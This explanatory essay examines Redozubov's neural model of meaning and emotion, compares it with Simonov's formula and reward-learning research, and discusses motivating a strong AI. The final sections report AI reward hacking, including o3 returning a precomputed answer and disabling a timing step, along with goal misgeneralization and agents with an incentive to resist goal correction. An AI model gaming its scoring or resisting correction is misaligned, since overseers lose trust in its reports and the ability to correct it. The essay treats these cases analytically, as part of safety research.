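# Alexey Redozubov's "Логика эмоций" (Logic of Emotions): emotions, sensations and motivation

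## Redozubov, his book and his model of the brain

Alexey Redozubov is an AI developer who writes, mostly in Russian, about how the brain works and how a machine might be built on the same principles. *Логика эмоций* (*Logic of Emotions*) is his book on emotions, sensations and motivation. Underline, a site that hosts recordings of conference talks, lists his affiliation as Truebraincomputing and describes him as a "Mathematic Neurophysiologist AI researcher and developer".

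His stated aim is strong artificial intelligence, which English-language authors usually call artificial general intelligence. In *Brain, meaning and the end of the world*, Redozubov explains that ordinary AI covers any computer activity that imitates human intelligence, while strong AI has to be general in the way human thinking is. He grants that the term has no exact definition, so he uses the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. Superhuman skill in one field is not enough, so a program may beat every human at chess, Go or the video game StarCraft and still not be strong AI.

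Any theory of what moves behaviour relies on a few everyday words. Suppose a woman cracks a walnut, tastes it and finds it rancid. The bitter taste is a sensation, something an organism feels from its senses or its body. Her disgust is an emotion, a felt state like fear or joy. She also judges, perhaps without noticing, that eating this nut is bad for her. This is an evaluation, a judgement of how good or bad a thing is for the one who undergoes it. Motivation is whatever makes an agent choose one action over another, here spitting the nut out over swallowing it. If she takes fewer nuts from that bowl afterwards, she has learned by reinforcement, in which actions with good results become more likely and actions with bad results less so. These are the ordinary senses of the words, not Redozubov's own definitions, and his theory may draw the line between sensation and emotion differently.

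### The book and his other writings

The date and publisher of *Логика эмоций* remain unconfirmed, as does whether it was printed or released online. *Discrete approach to machine learning* (Kashitsyn and Shabanov, 2025) cites seven of Redozubov's works, but not this book. Both men took part in early experiments in his team and know his work well, but their subject is the encoding of information, so they had no need to cite a book on emotion. Without a date, it is unclear whether Redozubov developed his theory of emotion before his model of the brain or built it on that model, and it would be a mistake to assume that either contains the ideas of the other.

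Redozubov's better-documented writings are partly popular and partly scholarly. He published two series of articles on Habr, a Russian-language site for programmers: *Логика мышления* (*Logic of Thinking*) and *Логика сознания* (*Logic of Consciousness*). A video version of the second has at least fourteen parts. Kashitsyn and Shabanov refer readers to these series for a popular description of his ideas, but warn that he never properly formalised many of the concepts in scientific articles, which makes the sources of those concepts hard to trace.

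Redozubov's scholarly work includes *Pattern-wave model of brain function. Mechanisms of information processing* (2014), which sets out how groups of neurons might recognise and broadcast signals. In 2017 he published a chapter on holographic memory in Ioan Opris and Manuel Casanova's edited volume on the physics of the mind and brain disorders. The chapter proposes a biological mechanism for associative memory, in which part of a memory calls up the rest, and explains how he thinks the hippocampus helps to make memories last. He and D. Klepikov wrote *The meaning of things as a concept of strong AI architecture* (2020) for the AGI-20 conference in June of that year. A series on the formalisation of meaning came out in 2021, with its second and third parts in the Russian journal *Онтология проектирования* (*Ontology of Designing*).

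### The wave model of 2014

An animal that fears dogs because one bit it must at least be able to recognise a dog and have some record of the bite. The 2014 paper covers recognition and memory.

Redozubov starts from a problem with conventional layered neural networks as models of the brain. Each layer needs the state of every neuron in the layer before it, but the bundles of nerve fibre that join regions of the brain are too thin to carry that much information. Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch had raised this problem about the visual cortex in 1947. Redozubov also objects that most models store what a network learns in the strength of its synapses, the contacts through which one neuron excites or inhibits another, so new learning tends to damage the old.

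His remedy is to put a second kind of memory outside the synapse. When a neuron fires, some of the chemical it releases leaks out of the synaptic gap and reaches nearby dendrites, the branches on which other neurons receive their signals. This leakage is called spillover. From published measurements of rodent cortex, Redozubov estimates that 10 to 20 sources affect the concentration of the chemical at any one spot on a dendrite. He calls such a spot a trap. In his calculation, a neuron has 25,000 of these sources along its dendrites, belonging to 650 neighbours in random order. So when any small group of neighbours fires together, there is a fair chance that the outputs of several of them meet somewhere on the neuron.

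He calculates that if 10 of the 650 neighbours fire and each trap has 15 sources, almost every neuron has a trap where the outputs of three active sources meet. About 29 per cent have one where four meet, and 1.6 per cent have one where five meet. The neurons in that 1.6 per cent could act as detectors for this particular group of active neighbours.

A detector is useful only if other signals leave it alone. For a vocabulary of 10,000 possible signals, Redozubov puts the risk that some other signal also sets off the trap at 0.4 per cent when the threshold is three active sources, and at about two in a hundred million when it is five. The formula he prints does not yield these numbers. It takes the probability that a signal produces exactly $K$ active sources in the trap to be

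$$p(K) = \binom{15}{K}\left(\frac{15}{650}\right)^{K}\left(1-\frac{15}{650}\right)^{15-K}$$

The probability of at least $K$ active sources, $P(K)$, is the sum of the terms from $K$ to 10, and the risk of a false alarm is $1-(1-P(K))^{9999}$. This risk is about 15 per cent at a threshold of five and close to 100 per cent at three. Raising the threshold to six brings it below 1 per cent, but by his own estimate only about one neuron in a thousand has a trap that good. Recognition that involves many neurons can still succeed when single neurons make mistakes. Still, the case for the precision of a single trap is much weaker than his figures suggest.

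To form a memory, the trap must also change after it detects a signal. Redozubov attributes this change to metabotropic receptors, proteins in the cell membrane that act on the neuron indirectly, through chemical messengers that greatly amplify a weak signal. Drawing on the Russian researcher A. N. Radchenko, he supposes that these receptors gather in clusters outside the synapses and that a cluster can lock for a long time into a sensitive or an insensitive state. Hundreds of thousands of clusters would let a neuron store a great many separate patterns of its neighbours' activity, whereas one set of synaptic weights lets it store only a single typical stimulus. He presents this as conjecture, saying that nobody can yet describe the mechanisms reliably, and two of his four listed assumptions begin with "apparently".

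The model he ran on a computer was simpler. His simulated cortex is a flat grid of neurons, each linked to all the neurons within a fixed radius. A compact group of them switches on and stays on. Any quiet neuron with enough active neighbours then has a small probability of firing once. Whether or not it fires, it stores a list of its active neighbours, and it keeps the lists from when it fired separate from those from when it stayed silent. Neurons that have just fired stay inactive for a while, but their spikes push neurons further out over the threshold, so a sparse, random-looking ring of activity spreads across the grid.

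On the next round chance plays no part for neurons that already have a matching list. If $M$ is a list that a neuron stored when it fired, and $s_i$ is 1 when neighbour $i$ is active and 0 when it is not, the neuron fires again whenever

$$\sum_{i \in M} s_i > K_{act}$$

where $K_{act}$ is a fixed threshold. A match with a list from the silent set keeps the neuron from joining in at random. The second wave therefore repeats the pattern of the first, and waves of the same pattern keep coming for as long as the original group stays active.

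A different starting group produces a different wave, even from the same place on the grid. The few spikes passing near a distant neuron are therefore enough to identify the group that started the wave. The model's central idea is that each signal is both a local pattern and a wave that allows the pattern to be identified elsewhere, so that in Redozubov's view any small patch of cortex has access to information about activity across the whole region. In the simulation, two waves could cross and come out unchanged. With too many waves at once, false matches multiplied until the entire sheet was exciting itself, which reminded him of an epileptic attack.

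He then joined two grids through a small patch on each, so that activity in the first patch was copied to the second. When a wave on the first grid reached its patch, it started a wave on the second grid whose pattern depended only on that of the first wave. Redozubov calls the link a wavefront tunnel and estimates that about a thousand fibres would be enough for one, which would resolve the shortage of wiring if real cortex works this way.

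Waves do cross the cortex, and Redozubov reproduces optical recordings from a rat in which one cycle takes 84 milliseconds. But the optical method cannot follow individual neurons, as he says, so these recordings cannot show whether a wave contains a recognisable pattern of spikes. The wave simulation does not test the traps or the receptor clusters either. Each simulated neuron is given its lists, so the program assumes the memory that the biology would have to supply.

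The paper's most relevant claim for a theory of motivation is that Redozubov's simulated networks reproduced reinforcement learning "quite naturally", along with other abilities of the brain such as generalisation and associative memory. He makes this claim in a single sentence of his overview, describes no procedure for it and reports no result. His published algorithm contains nothing that could serve as a reward. Whether a neuron stores a list depends on how many of its neighbours are active, and the set the list goes into depends on whether the neuron fired. Neither step takes into account whether things went well or badly for the organism. The paper does not mention emotion.

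### Minicolumns, contexts and meaning

By 2020 the model's unit had changed from the single neuron to the minicolumn, a narrow vertical group of neurons that runs through the thickness of the cortex. Redozubov and Klepikov treat it as the brain's basic processor. Redozubov seems to have kept his older ideas, since the topics on his Underline profile include information waves and clusters of receptors alongside cortical minicolumns. The waves also have a use in the new model, because every minicolumn in a zone has to receive the same incoming description, and a wave that crosses the whole zone would deliver it.

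Each minicolumn then applies its own transformation rule, which Redozubov calls a context, to the information it receives. This produces one possible interpretation, which the minicolumn compares with what it holds in memory. All the minicolumns in the zone do this at the same time. On this theory, the interpretation that most closely matches something in memory is the meaning of the information, and the rule that produced it identifies the context that applies. In a roughly similar way, a codebreaker with enough machines could try every key on a message at once, and the key that produced readable text would reveal both the message and the cipher's setting.

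According to Kashitsyn and Shabanov, one of the 2021 papers shows how contexts for the visual cortex could form a space with several dimensions, including orientation and horizontal and vertical shifts. If a letter A is tilted by thirty degrees, most minicolumns rotate it by the wrong amount and get a shape that matches nothing in memory. One rotates it back by thirty degrees, gets an upright A and finds a match. The brain then knows both that the letter is an A and that it is tilted, without needing a separate memory of the letter for every angle.

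*Formalization of the meaning. Part 1* (2021) turns this into an argument about concepts in general. Concepts are usually defined by characteristic features, and many attempts at strong AI have used such definitions. Redozubov proposes defining a concept by a point of view instead. Around each concept there can be a context, in which the description of the rest of the world changes according to certain rules. If the description makes sense within that context, the thing is present. The theory therefore depends heavily on what counts as "adequate", his term for an interpretation that makes sense. The 2020 paper tests adequacy by closeness to memory. This measures familiarity, so a familiar danger passes as easily as a familiar pleasure. To get from meaning to action, the model needs something more, which Redozubov and Klepikov look for in the modelling of possible situations.

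There is some independent evidence on the lower levels of the theory. Kashitsyn and Shabanov adopted Redozubov's scheme, in which each concept has a code, a long string of ones and zeros with few ones, and similar concepts have similar codes. They tried it on Russian and English word forms and on chemical markers used in the study of tissue. Their program arranged the codes on a plane so that similar ones lay together, and the resulting maps resembled the pinwheel patterns that biologists find in the visual cortex. They also implemented Redozubov's method for locating the points of activity on such a map, but later replaced it with their own. His proposal for generating codes by random projection worked, but they had difficulty balancing sensitivity against the density of the codes. The codes they obtained capture the structure of the material, but they say this does not yet amount to interpreting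 what it means.

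## How sensations, emotions and evaluations direct behaviour

The text of *Логика эмоций* could not be found, so Redozubov's definitions of sensation and emotion, his examples, and his account of goals and values remain unknown. His papers on the brain are relevant to some of the same questions, and two established theories answer them directly. The Soviet physiologist Pavel Simonov explained emotion in terms of needs and information. Research on reward learning explains changes in behaviour by the difference between expected and actual results.

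### Sensation and judgement in Redozubov's papers

Redozubov's 2014 paper distinguishes two forms of information, though it does not separate sensation from emotion. Redozubov supposes that the senses send the brain an analog description, which keeps the layout of the original, as the optic nerve keeps the layout of the retina. The primary sensory areas turn this into a "semantic" description, a limited set of signals that each have a meaning. Other areas of the cortex, including those that control movement, work from semantic descriptions and form their own concepts as experience accumulates.

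On this account, reflexes aside, the woman with the rancid walnut acts on something closer to the concept "rancid" than to the raw taste, because that is what her motor cortex receives. This explains what her action depends on, but not why rancidness is a reason to reject the nut. The distinction between analog and semantic information also does not match the one between sensation and emotion, since "red" is as much a concept as "frightening".

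Sensations usually arrive several at a time. In the 2014 paper, the model combines signals by pooling them, so a neuron counts as active if it belongs to any of the signals present. Redozubov compares this to a Bloom filter, a computing method that packs a set of items into one string of bits and can quickly check whether a given item is in the set. A neuron that has stored one signal can still recognise it in a mixture of a few signals. But pooling doesn't determine how to weigh signals against each other. If the walnut is both sweet and rancid, the pooled signal preserves both facts but not how much sweetness would make up for the rancidity.

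A judgement can change later behaviour only if some trace of it lasts. According to Redozubov, a combination of factors determines whether a memory lasts, but he names only repetition of the signal. With some settings, his simulated cortex learns gradually, with each wave travelling a little further than the last until the pattern covers the whole sheet. Repetition is a reasonable explanation of how a child learns the way to school, but a poor one of why a single bite can leave a child afraid of dogs. A strong evaluation could be one of the unnamed factors, although Redozubov neither proposes this nor rules it out.

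Even if the brain models possible situations, as in Redozubov's later theory, someone who imagines both swallowing the nut and spitting it out must still prefer one to the other. Redozubov and Klepikov may have looked for the source of that preference in work on adaptive critics, since they cite Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch's 1997 paper on the subject. An adaptive critic is a program in which one part chooses actions and another, the critic, learns to estimate how well things will go in the long run. One citation is thin evidence, but it suggests that by 2020 Redozubov thought his model could use reward learning.

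### Simonov's formula

For Simonov, preferences start from needs. Zhao, in *Theoretical Construction of an Emotion-Linked Behavior Formula and Its Application*, gives his formula as

$$E = -N(I_n - I_a)$$

where $E$ is the emotion, $N$ the strength of a need, $I_n$ the information necessary to meet it and $I_a$ the information available.

Suppose a walker is lost in a wood at dusk. On an arbitrary scale, her need to get home has a strength of 8. She needs 10 units of information to find the way and has 6, so her emotion is $-8(10-6) = -32$, which we might call fear. Then she finds a map, which brings her information to 13. Her emotion becomes $-8(10-13) = +24$, or relief. If she had lost her way at noon, with nowhere to be, her need might have been only 2, and the same gap of 4 units would have produced $-8$, a mild unease.

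Under the formula, emotion is zero when the available information equals the necessary information, however strong the need. This fits breathing, which people rarely notice until it becomes difficult. It fits a burnt hand less well, because a cook who burns herself beside a running tap knows exactly what to do and still feels pain. The formula seems to describe fear and relief better than pain, which is some reason to distinguish sensation from emotion.

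The formula's main weakness is measurement. Zhao finds it intuitively convincing but points out that it does not explicitly define $I_n$ and $I_a$. Zhao takes $I_a$ to be a description, in language, of the agent's current state, and $I_n$ to be a description of the state it expects to reach. That expectation comes largely from other people, from whom a person learns what deserves attention and what is worth having. The person combines other people's traits into a standard that matches no single individual. For any one matter, the standard is a range centred on what the person could achieve with full effort. If they can't think of a way to get from their present state to the target, they lower the target. But people tend to underestimate difficulties, so they often aim too high and end up frustrated. They may also never re-examine an expectation once they have formed it.

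This is at least an answer to where learned goals come from, and it allows the same object to mean different things to different people. In Zhao's example, a painting may mean little to someone who once owned a better one, and a great deal to someone who pursued it for years and paid a lot for it. A third person may feel nothing and wonder what it would sell for.

Zhao also extends the formula from emotion to behaviour. Acting on an emotion brings new stimuli and therefore new emotions, which can encourage the action or hold it back. Zhao adds a term for this secondary process and applies the result to familiar types such as the wage earner and the independent entrepreneur. Zhao counts these illustrations as a verification, but verifying the formula would require predicting something new, and the illustrations only show that it can describe behaviour we already know about.

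The formula has the awkward implication that a person can close an unpleasant gap by giving up the goal. If the walker stopped caring about getting home, $N$ would fall to zero and her fear would disappear. Zhao considers Cynic philosophers and Buddhist ascetics, who claim to renounce all pursuits, and replies that they either embrace that state or act from a vow to save all beings. This may be right about them, but the formula still gives no reason to prefer meeting a need to losing it, except that a surplus of information feels good.

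Other Russian work also ties emotion to goals. Юматов (2022), in *Двойственность природы эмоций и стресса* (*The Dual Nature of Emotions and Stress*), reviews the physiologist Pyotr Anokhin's "biological theory of emotions", which gives emotion a key role in organising the start and end of goal-directed behaviour. Anokhin held that an unmet need feels bad at the start, and that success feels good at the end because the result matches what the brain expected. Alexandrov and Sams, in *Emotion and consciousness*, go further and treat emotion and consciousness as features of a single organisation of behaviour, at different levels, rather than as products of quite different brain mechanisms. If they are right, no separate part of the brain adds "good" or "bad" to a finished perception.

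Redozubov and Simonov both rely on comparing information. In Redozubov's model the cortex compares an interpretation with memory, while Simonov's theory compares what the organism knows with what it needs to know. The important difference is the role of need. If a rat that knows a maze well finds its usual route to the food blocked, the walls and its memories of them are the same whether it is hungry or full, so matching against memory should yield the same interpretation. Simonov's formula predicts more distress when the rat is hungry. It also predicts that hunger and uncertainty multiply, so distress disappears when either is absent. Redozubov could treat hunger as one more signal in the description, but he would still need a rule for how hunger changes the value of everything else.

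### Reward prediction error

Simonov's formula describes an emotion at one moment and leaves open how it changes what the organism does next time. Reward-learning theory is mainly about that change. Its central quantity is the reward prediction error, the difference between how good an outcome proved and how good the learner expected it to be:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward received on moving from situation $s$ to the next situation $s'$. The value $V$ of a situation is the reward the learner expects from then on, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. After each step the learner adds a fraction of $\delta$ to $V(s)$.

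Suppose a monkey sees a light at an unpredictable moment and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and the fraction one half. The light's value starts at 0, so the juice produces an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, and the light's value rises to 0.5. Next time the error at the juice is only 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. After many trials the value is close to 1 and the juice produces almost no error. The error now occurs at the light, where it is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$. If the light comes on but the juice does not arrive, the error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$.

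Wolfram Schultz and colleagues saw this pattern when they recorded from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. Before learning, the neurons fired a burst when the monkeys received juice. After learning, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice and hardly responded to the juice. When the expected juice did not come, their firing dropped at about the time it was due. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how the recordings matched the equation.

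The recordings alone could not show that dopamine causes learning. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats in 2013, using an effect called blocking. The rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water. The experimenters then added a light to the sound and gave the same sugar water. Normally rats learn little about the light, because the sound already predicts the reward and leaves no error to learn from. When the experimenters activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn about the light.

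Blocking is also the observation that best separates reward learning from a theory based on repetition. The rats repeatedly see the light paired with the reward but don't learn to act on it, as they should if repetition were enough. However, Redozubov's consolidation rule concerns patterns of activity in the cortex, and a rat might remember the light well without treating it as a sign of sugar. Blocking therefore counts against repetition as an explanation of motivated behaviour but leaves open whether repetition explains memory. Redozubov and the reward-learning researchers agree that experience leaves lasting physical changes in the brain that shape its later responses.

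Some researchers identify emotions with quantities in the reward-learning equations. *Функциональная модель эмоций в обучении с подкреплением* (*A Functional Model of Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*; Лятифов, Косыгин and Савельева, 2025) treats emotions as internal signals that affect how an agent adapts and which strategy it chooses, and connects them with prediction errors, the value function and uncertainty. *Разработка системы эмоциональной оценки на основе обучения с подкреплением* (*Development of an Emotional Appraisal System Based on Reinforcement Learning*; Майорова, Таланов and Лоуи, 2016) describes an earlier system of emotional evaluation that combined reward learning with methods inspired by neurobiology and simulated the activity of brain structures. Such models can give disappointment a precise role as a negative prediction error, but they do not show that a system with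 such an error feels disappointed.

Researchers also dispute the equation itself. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported in 2022 that when mice received sugar water at random times, their dopamine response to it grew with experience. The standard theory does not predict this growth, since the mice could not have been getting worse at predicting the sugar water. The researchers proposed that dopamine helps an animal look back from an important event to find its cause. In 2024, Samuel Gershman and colleagues replied to several challenges of this kind. They argued that a broader version of the prediction error can explain much of what the original cannot, but accepted that some findings may need a different theory.

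### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge's experiments suggest that an animal's drive to pursue a reward is separate from its enjoyment of it, and that dopamine affects the drive rather than the enjoyment. He measures enjoyment by facial reactions to taste. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter. In 1989 he and his colleagues destroyed most of the dopamine supply to the forebrain in a group of rats. The rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips as usual when sugar touched their tongues. Mice with a mutation that leaves them with extra dopamine run to a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice but show no more sign of enjoying it.

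Berridge calls the two things "wanting" and "liking". He uses quotation marks because he means brain processes that need not be conscious. His results are evidence against any theory in which the pleasure an action brings is the only motive for it. It is also not obvious how Simonov's single quantity $E$ could represent an animal that likes a thing but does not want it.

The simple reward equation also makes it hard to explain a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge. They taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a state the rats had never been in before. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again. A stored value can change only through new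 experience, so a learner that relied on stored values alone should have backed away at least once more. Simonov's emphasis on need explains this better, since a change of need can alter behaviour immediately.

Do people act to obtain a pleasant feeling, or because past evaluations have shaped what they do? In rats, at least, the answer depends on how long they have practised the action. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, made them ill after they ate that food. The rats later pressed less, although pressing had never been followed by illness. They seem to have taken into account that pressing would bring food and that they now wanted it less. But Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing almost as much as if they had never been made ill.

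Redozubov's later model fits the behaviour of the rats that stopped pressing the lever. An animal that models possible situations can foresee the food and reject it, if it can evaluate what it foresees. The overtrained rats are harder for him to explain. If modelling were the only source of behaviour, an animal should lose interest in spoiled food no matter how often it had pressed the lever before. A complete theory would also need to include stored habits and explain when they control behaviour.

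## What the theory implies for motivating a strong AI

Redozubov has published little about what a strong AI would want. His fullest statement is a page and a half on behaviour in *The meaning of things as a concept of strong AI architecture*, which was the subject of an online talk at the AGI-20 conference on 24 June 2020. The full text is in the conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Panov et al., 2020). In the paper, Redozubov and Klepikov explain how a brain, or a machine built like one, chooses what to do, and they treat the ability to evaluate outcomes as learned from experience. They add that a theory of emotions and explanations of love and humour follow from their approach, but they do not set that theory out. They also do not discuss whether a strong AI would be dangerous, who should decide its initial values, or how to stop it if it goes wrong.

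*Brain, meaning and the end of the world* mentions the language model GPT-3, so it dates from 2020 or later. In its closing lines, Redozubov describes the accompanying video as a provocation meant to make people curious about meaning. The title, which might suggest a warning about AI, is therefore poor evidence of how he sees the risk, and his view of it remains unknown.

### How the model chooses an action

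In the 2020 model, a minicolumn's context can be a model of one possible action. All the minicolumns receive a description of the current situation, $S$. Minicolumn $N$ predicts the situation $S'_N$ that would follow from its own action, and a component called the Critic compares this prediction with memory and gives it a score, $V_N$. The brain then takes the action with the best score:

$$S'_N = \mathrm{Model}_N(S), \qquad N^{*} = \arg\max_N V_N(S'_N)$$

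Suppose a kitchen robot cracks a walnut that smells odd. One minicolumn predicts the result of putting the kernel in the bowl, another of throwing it away, and a third of cracking a second nut to compare. If the Critic scores these at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, the robot throws the nut away. Redozubov and Klepikov also allow a probabilistic choice, so that the machine can explore. If the robot chose in proportion to the scores, it would throw the nut away half the time and put it in the bowl about one time in seven. It would sometimes choose badly, but a machine that always took the top-scoring action might never correct wrong scores for the others.

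To support the probabilistic version, they say that recent work confirms that quantum mechanics plays a role in the brain's decisions. They cite Ji-An Li and colleagues' *Quantum reinforcement learning during human decision-making* (2020), which fitted equations borrowed from quantum theory to people's choices in a gambling task. Such equations can describe choices well even if neurons don't rely on quantum effects.

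The Critic comes from research on adaptive critics, which Redozubov and Klepikov cite as a way to learn when there are too many situations and actions to try every combination. A learner that scores every action in every situation needs 50,000 scores for 1,000 situations and 50 actions. If it can predict where each action leads, it needs only 1,000, one per situation.

Long plans are harder because the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. Redozubov and Klepikov estimate that one zone of the cortex has about a million minicolumns. With ten options at each step, there are a million possible plans of six steps and ten million of seven. A machine that gave each plan its own minicolumn would soon run out, so the Critic's scores have to hold most of its information about the long run.

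### Where the evaluations come from

Since closeness to memory measures only familiarity, the Critic's memory must also contain some record of how well things turned out. Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch's 1997 paper on adaptive critics has a term for this. In the simplest of their designs, the critic estimates $J$, the discounted sum of all future utility:

$$J(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, U(t+k)$$

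Here $U$ is the utility of a single moment, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Training reduces the gap between $J(t)$ and $U(t) + \gamma J(t+1)$, which is essentially the reward prediction error. The critic learns $J$ from experience, but the designer has to supply $U$.

Redozubov and Klepikov's $V$ corresponds to $J$, but their scheme has no counterpart to $U$. This omission is serious because a machine that learns all its evaluations needs something to learn them from. With an empty memory, it would have no reason to prefer any future to any other.

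Evolution could supply a starting point. In *A model of evolution and learning* (2005), Vladimir Red'ko, Oleg Mosalov and Prokhorov simulated populations of stock-trading agents, each with an adaptive critic. Over the generations, the best agents came to inherit a trading strategy that their ancestors had to learn. But the researchers still had to choose making money as the agents' goal.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives inborn evaluation a much larger part in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a learning system, which includes the cortex and makes up about 96 per cent of the brain's volume, and a steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning system starts with no useful knowledge. It produces a thought, such as a plan to open the fridge, and other learned circuits predict which inborn reactions the plan will call for, such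 as salivating. The steering system uses these predictions and the state of the body to determine whether the thought is worth pursuing. Its reactions to what happens next correct the predictions. In an AI of this type, programmers would write the steering system.

Redozubov's model is mostly about the cortex, and Byrnes's proposal would fill that gap. Redozubov and Klepikov argue for copying the brain because it evolved over millions of years, and that argument seems to apply to the inborn circuits too. But evolution also gave people spite and a taste for status, so an engineer might not want to copy every circuit. Byrnes considers giving an AI something like human social instincts, but nobody yet knows in enough detail how those instincts work.

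It is less clear whether the machine would also need emotions. The 2020 mechanism runs on scores alone, and Redozubov and Klepikov present emotion as something their approach explains, not something the mechanism requires. In people, scoring and emotion may be hard to separate. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues reported in 1997 that players in a card game began to sweat before drawing from a risky deck, and began to avoid it, before they could say what was wrong with it. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex did not sweat in advance and kept choosing badly. Tiago Maia and James McClelland found in 2004 that players usually knew more about the decks than the original questions had revealed, so the bodily reaction may matter less than it seemed. Even if people need that reaction, a number might serve the same purpose in a machine without the machine feeling anything.

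### Does designing the evaluations settle what the machine will want?

There is a good case that the designer's choice of reward determines the machine's preferences. In the 2020 model, the machine does whatever the Critic scores highest, and no other component has preferences of its own. Under ideal conditions, the reward also determines those scores. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that one simple form of reinforcement learning finds the correct values if the learner stores a separate value for each action in each situation and keeps trying them all. Two machines with the same reward would then end up with the same preferences.

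But evaluations that determine a program's behaviour can still produce the wrong behaviour if the designer chose the wrong reward. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

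A learner can also attach value to something that merely accompanied the reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained agents on a video game, rewarding them for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this mistake much rarer, so the range of a learner's experience matters as well as the design of its reward.

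Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a learner need not come to want reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that came just before it, which were mostly about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no particular reason to seize it, because it has never been rewarded for thinking about pressing it. Similarly, many people refuse heroin even though they believe it would feel wonderful.

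Turner accepts that an agent could be built to seek reward, and the machine in the 2020 paper searches for the highest score. His argument still partly applies, because the machine uses its current Critic to score the situations it predicts. If the robot considered rewiring its Critic to give everything full marks, it would predict a dirty kitchen and an altered Critic. Its current Critic, trained on clean kitchens, should score that prediction low. Tom Everitt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with formal models in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Agents that judge the future by their current reward function have no incentive to corrupt it, though some have an incentive to stop people from changing it.

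The protection may not last. A robot that sometimes acts at random could press the button by accident, and the reward would then raise the score of button-pressing. Even without an accident, its memories may be ambiguous. Suppose every rewarded moment in memory has a clean floor, a smiling owner and a pressed button, and the Critic counts how many of these it finds in a predicted situation. A clean floor in an empty house and a dirty floor with a pressed button would each score one, and nothing in the design of the reward breaks the tie. The order of learning might break it, since the blocking effect seen in rats suggests that the floor would keep most of the value if the robot had learned about clean floors long before it noticed the button.

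Byrnes is less confident than Turner that a learner will stay indifferent to reward. Inborn circuits can detect sugar but cannot recognize a learned concept such as "a job offer", so which concepts acquire value depends on what happened to come before the reward. Reward itself may be one of those concepts, so he expects a brain-like AI to have some desire for it, as many people do for pleasure, though not necessarily one that overrides everything else.

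A further difficulty comes from the 2020 paper, where Redozubov and Klepikov hold that thinking and doing are basically the same, in that a thought is an act that changes the brain's picture of the world instead of moving a muscle. If one Critic scores both, thinking "the floor is clean" when it is dirty leads to a high-scoring picture with much less effort than sweeping. They do not raise this problem. A machine built on their model would need some way to keep it from choosing beliefs because they score well.

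### Agents that care how they are scored

Some AI agents have pursued a high score at the expense of the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast version of a small program. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it. It also disabled a step that the software needed to time the work accurately.

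The test does not prove that o3 valued the score for its own sake, because a habit of taking shortcuts that training had rewarded would look much the same. Misunderstanding the task is a less likely explanation, since o3 answered no all ten times METR asked whether this kind of cheating matched the user's intentions. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks the general problem is severe. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he warned that training optimizes for what people can measure, which may drift away from what they want, and that it could also produce systems that seek influence, because such systems may score well in training.

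Today's AI agents and a machine with Redozubov's Critic both learn from evaluations of how well they did. The agents' behaviour is therefore evidence against assuming that a learner will care only about what its makers meant to reward, and anyone who built his machine would have to show why it was an exception. But the agents do not use Redozubov's model, so their behaviour cannot show that his machine would behave as they do, or confirm or refute what he says about minicolumns, contexts or the brain.

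### Correcting a bad evaluation

Goertzel and colleagues also included Koen Holtman's paper *Towards AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. Holtman proposes giving an agent an input that lets people correct its goals after they switch it on, and changing the agent's calculations to remove much of its incentive to interfere with those corrections.

Redozubov's design could make such corrections difficult. He and Klepikov suppose that every minicolumn in a zone holds a complete copy of the zone's memory, which they compare to a blockchain. They use this to explain why surgeons cannot remove a memory by cutting out one piece of cortex. If the Critic's evaluations are part of that memory, an engineer would have to change about a million copies to delete one. In the model, the brain can also recognise something in every context after learning it in one. A robot that burned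 itself on a stove would be wary of stoves seen from any angle, but it would also apply a mistaken evaluation in every context.

The model allows one safeguard that Redozubov and Klepikov do not propose. Each predicted outcome reaches the Critic before the machine acts, so engineers could record the predictions and block an action whose expected result they disliked. But they would first have to translate the predictions, because in the 2020 paper each zone of the cortex has its own language. From the scores alone, the engineers would know that the robot expected something good, but not what it was.
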